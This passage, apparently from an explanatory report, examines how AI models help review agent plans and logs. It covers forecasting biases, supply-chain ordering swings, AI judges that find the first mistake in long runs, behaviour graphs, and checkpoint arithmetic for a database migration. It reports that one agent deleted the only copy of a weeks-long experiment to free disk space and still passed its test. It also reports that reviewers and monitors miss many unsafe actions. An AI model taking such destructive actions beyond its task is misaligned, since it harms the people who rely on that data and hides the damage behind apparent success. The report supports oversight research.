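The models did worse on the midterm question that involved drawing a stock from its flows, where ChatGPT scored 80%, Gemini 60% and DeepSeek 13%, compared with 91% for the students. But they lost marks mainly because they described the curve instead of drawing it, and their descriptions were mostly reasonable. The scores come from one midterm and one final, so they are only a rough guide. An exam question also states the flows, but a model reading an agent's plan has to detect that something is accumulating.

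Forecasts further ahead may be less reliable. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) had models predict how a series of numbers would continue. It found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made largely rational short-term forecasts, but their longer-term forecasts had biases like those of people. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Controlling a process with delays looks harder for models than answering questions about one. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models in the beer game, like people, don't fully account for beer they have already ordered. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), three types of AI agent ran a simulated supply chain. Orders from the agents playing the retailer varied 7 to 25 times as much as customer demand, compared with 6 to 7 times for a simple ordering rule.

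Those agents did mention incoming shipments in their explanations, so they seem to have kept track of what was on order. But they bought in bursts, placing large orders for several weeks and then none. An overseer who asks a model how far to loosen the matching rule for duplicate customers should therefore not assume that the model will avoid the swings that people cause.

Asking several models is of limited help because they can make similar errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) compared the decisions of seven models in a financial market and found that the more capable ones made more similar errors. Averaging any number of models would still leave about half of a single model's variance. If one model overlooks the time zones, the others may too.

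A model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that relying on a model can also increase a person's bias. A reviewer can reduce this risk by asking the model to write out the calculation instead of giving a forecast. The reviewer can then test the formula on an easy case, such as a store that ten people enter and five leave each minute, before using it on the agent's plan.

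### Finding faults in long runs

An agent can do serious damage and still pass its final test. In one run that Rahman and colleagues studied, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks, but the agent finished its own task and the run counted as solved.

The researchers collected 2,518 runs on software, terminal and scientific tasks. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. In 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct, so a reviewer who checked only that step would have seen nothing wrong. A search for suspicious keywords missed 77% of the unsafe actions that a full reading found.

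Six AI models then tried to find the first mistake in a subset of the runs. On terminal runs, which averaged 33 steps, the best model named the right step 32% of the time. On software runs, which averaged 28 steps, the best model was right 27% of the time. On scientific runs, which averaged only ten steps, the best model was right 63% of the time. On the two longer kinds of run, the best models came within three steps of the mistake about half the time, so they could at least show a reviewer which part of the log to read.

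The models did better at telling whether a run had failed, but not well enough to rely on. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed runs and wrongly flagged about 55% of the good ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only about 17% of the good runs but missed two-thirds of the failures. Half the runs in this test had failed. If only one in ten of a company's runs failed, GPT-5.5 would give its reviewers about six false alarms for every failure it caught.

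Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model, Scout, on the marked runs, and it located mistakes better than the larger models did. Using Scout to choose the best of an agent's several attempts at a task raised the success rate from 82% to 90% on a set of terminal tasks and from 76% to 78% on software tasks. This method would suit the migration if the agent made its attempts on copies, because an attempt that deleted the original database would leave nothing for the next one to work on.

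Dividing the search among specialised models may help too. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, used separate AI judges for questions such as whether the agent followed its plan and whether it used its tools correctly. On 59 runs with 281 known errors, the judges together found 95% of the errors and located 86%, while a single general judge found 55% and located 49%. These percentages don't count false alarms, and several judges have more chances to raise them than a single judge does. Most of the researchers work at Snowflake, a data company that also tested the method on its own agent.

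The judge of plan quality was one of the weaker ones. It found 52% of the errors in its area with instructions the researchers wrote by hand, and 76% with automatically improved instructions. It was also the least consistent when it judged the same run twice. This fits METR's finding that models are worse at work that nobody can check quickly.

Another approach is to organise the evidence before a model reads it. Sun and colleagues developed the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which groups log entries by what the user asked for, what the agent did and what came back. Each group links to the original entries, so a reviewer can check them. Ordinary software builds the graph without a language model.

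Sun and colleagues tested the graph with eight models on three sets of 100 cases. One set used real coding sessions in which a user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. The models saw only what came before the objection and had to identify the decision the user would object to. The two best models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 61% of the sessions with the graph and in 55% with the raw log. The graph helped most models on most measures, but the gains were usually modest.

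The set most relevant to an incomplete plan tested whether models could spot missing requirements. The researchers removed several conditions from a software description, and the models compared it with the finished code to find the missing conditions. The best score with the graph was 0.56, where 1 means finding every omission without false alarms. A reviewer could use such a tool to find gaps in a plan, but a clean report wouldn't mean there were none, and there is no finished code to compare with at the planning stage.

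The main limit on using these results to approve plans is that someone reading a log can see that 4,000 donor records became 3,400, while someone reading the plan has to predict the loss. A fault-finding model could partly address this by checking each step as the agent takes it, which Rahman and colleagues suggest as future work. The model would have to identify faults correctly before the agent did anything irreversible.

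Sun and colleagues also connected their graph to Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the plan included two measures of success without ranking them. Codex noticed this before starting and asked the user, who chose one. It hadn't asked when run without the tool. Five selected cases can't show how often this would work. The larger tests score models, so they don't show whether people make better decisions after reading the models' reports.

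### Checkpoints and reversible steps

A checkpoint is a point where the agent saves the state of its work and a person or program checks it before the agent continues. If the check fails, the agent goes back to the last saved state and tries again.

Suppose the migration has a checkpoint after every ten steps. At 99% reliability per step, each block of ten succeeds 90% of the time. If the check catches every failure and the agent can repeat each failed block once, the whole migration succeeds 96% of the time instead of 67%. If the check catches only 80% of failed blocks, the migration succeeds about 90% of the time.

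Checkpoints also reduce how much a reviewer overestimates the chance of success. A reviewer who averages the steps' success rates and expects 99% success is 32 percentage points too high for the whole plan, but only nine points too high for a block of ten steps. The reviewer also knows how the first block went before the second begins.

More checkpoints aren't always better. The next table assumes that each step takes 6 minutes, each checkpoint takes 15 minutes and catches every fault, restoring the saved state takes no time, and the agent repeats a failed block until it works.

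| Steps between checkpoints | Chance that a block works first time | Average time for the migration |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67% | 6.4 hours |
| 20 | 82% | 5.5 hours |
| 10 | 90% | 5.5 hours |
| 5 | 95% | 6.3 hours |
| 1 | 99% | 14.1 hours |

Checking every ten steps takes no longer than checking every 20, because the extra checks save about as much time in repeated work as they add. Checking every step more than doubles the time. It would also bring back the problem of reviewers approving dozens of requests without reading them.

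Repeating a block helps only with errors that don't occur every time, not with a false belief such as the one about time zones. To catch that, the check should use something the agent didn't produce, such as a few old orders whose times the staff know from printed receipts.

The saved state also has to include the data. Pakhomov and colleagues found that agents did worse when someone corrected their history but left the error in place, so restoring the conversation without the database could do more harm than good.

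Some steps can't be undone, but the company can often replace them with reversible ones. For example, the agent could make the old database read-only and keep it for two months, long enough for the monthly report to fail at least once. The reviewer then wouldn't have to judge the whole plan correctly on the day of the migration.

If the company keeps the old database, it pays for storage and holds a second copy of its customers' personal data, which it may have promised to delete. The old database also becomes less useful each day. A week after the website switches to the new database, the old one is missing a week of orders. Going back to it then means either losing those orders or copying them across, which is another migration.
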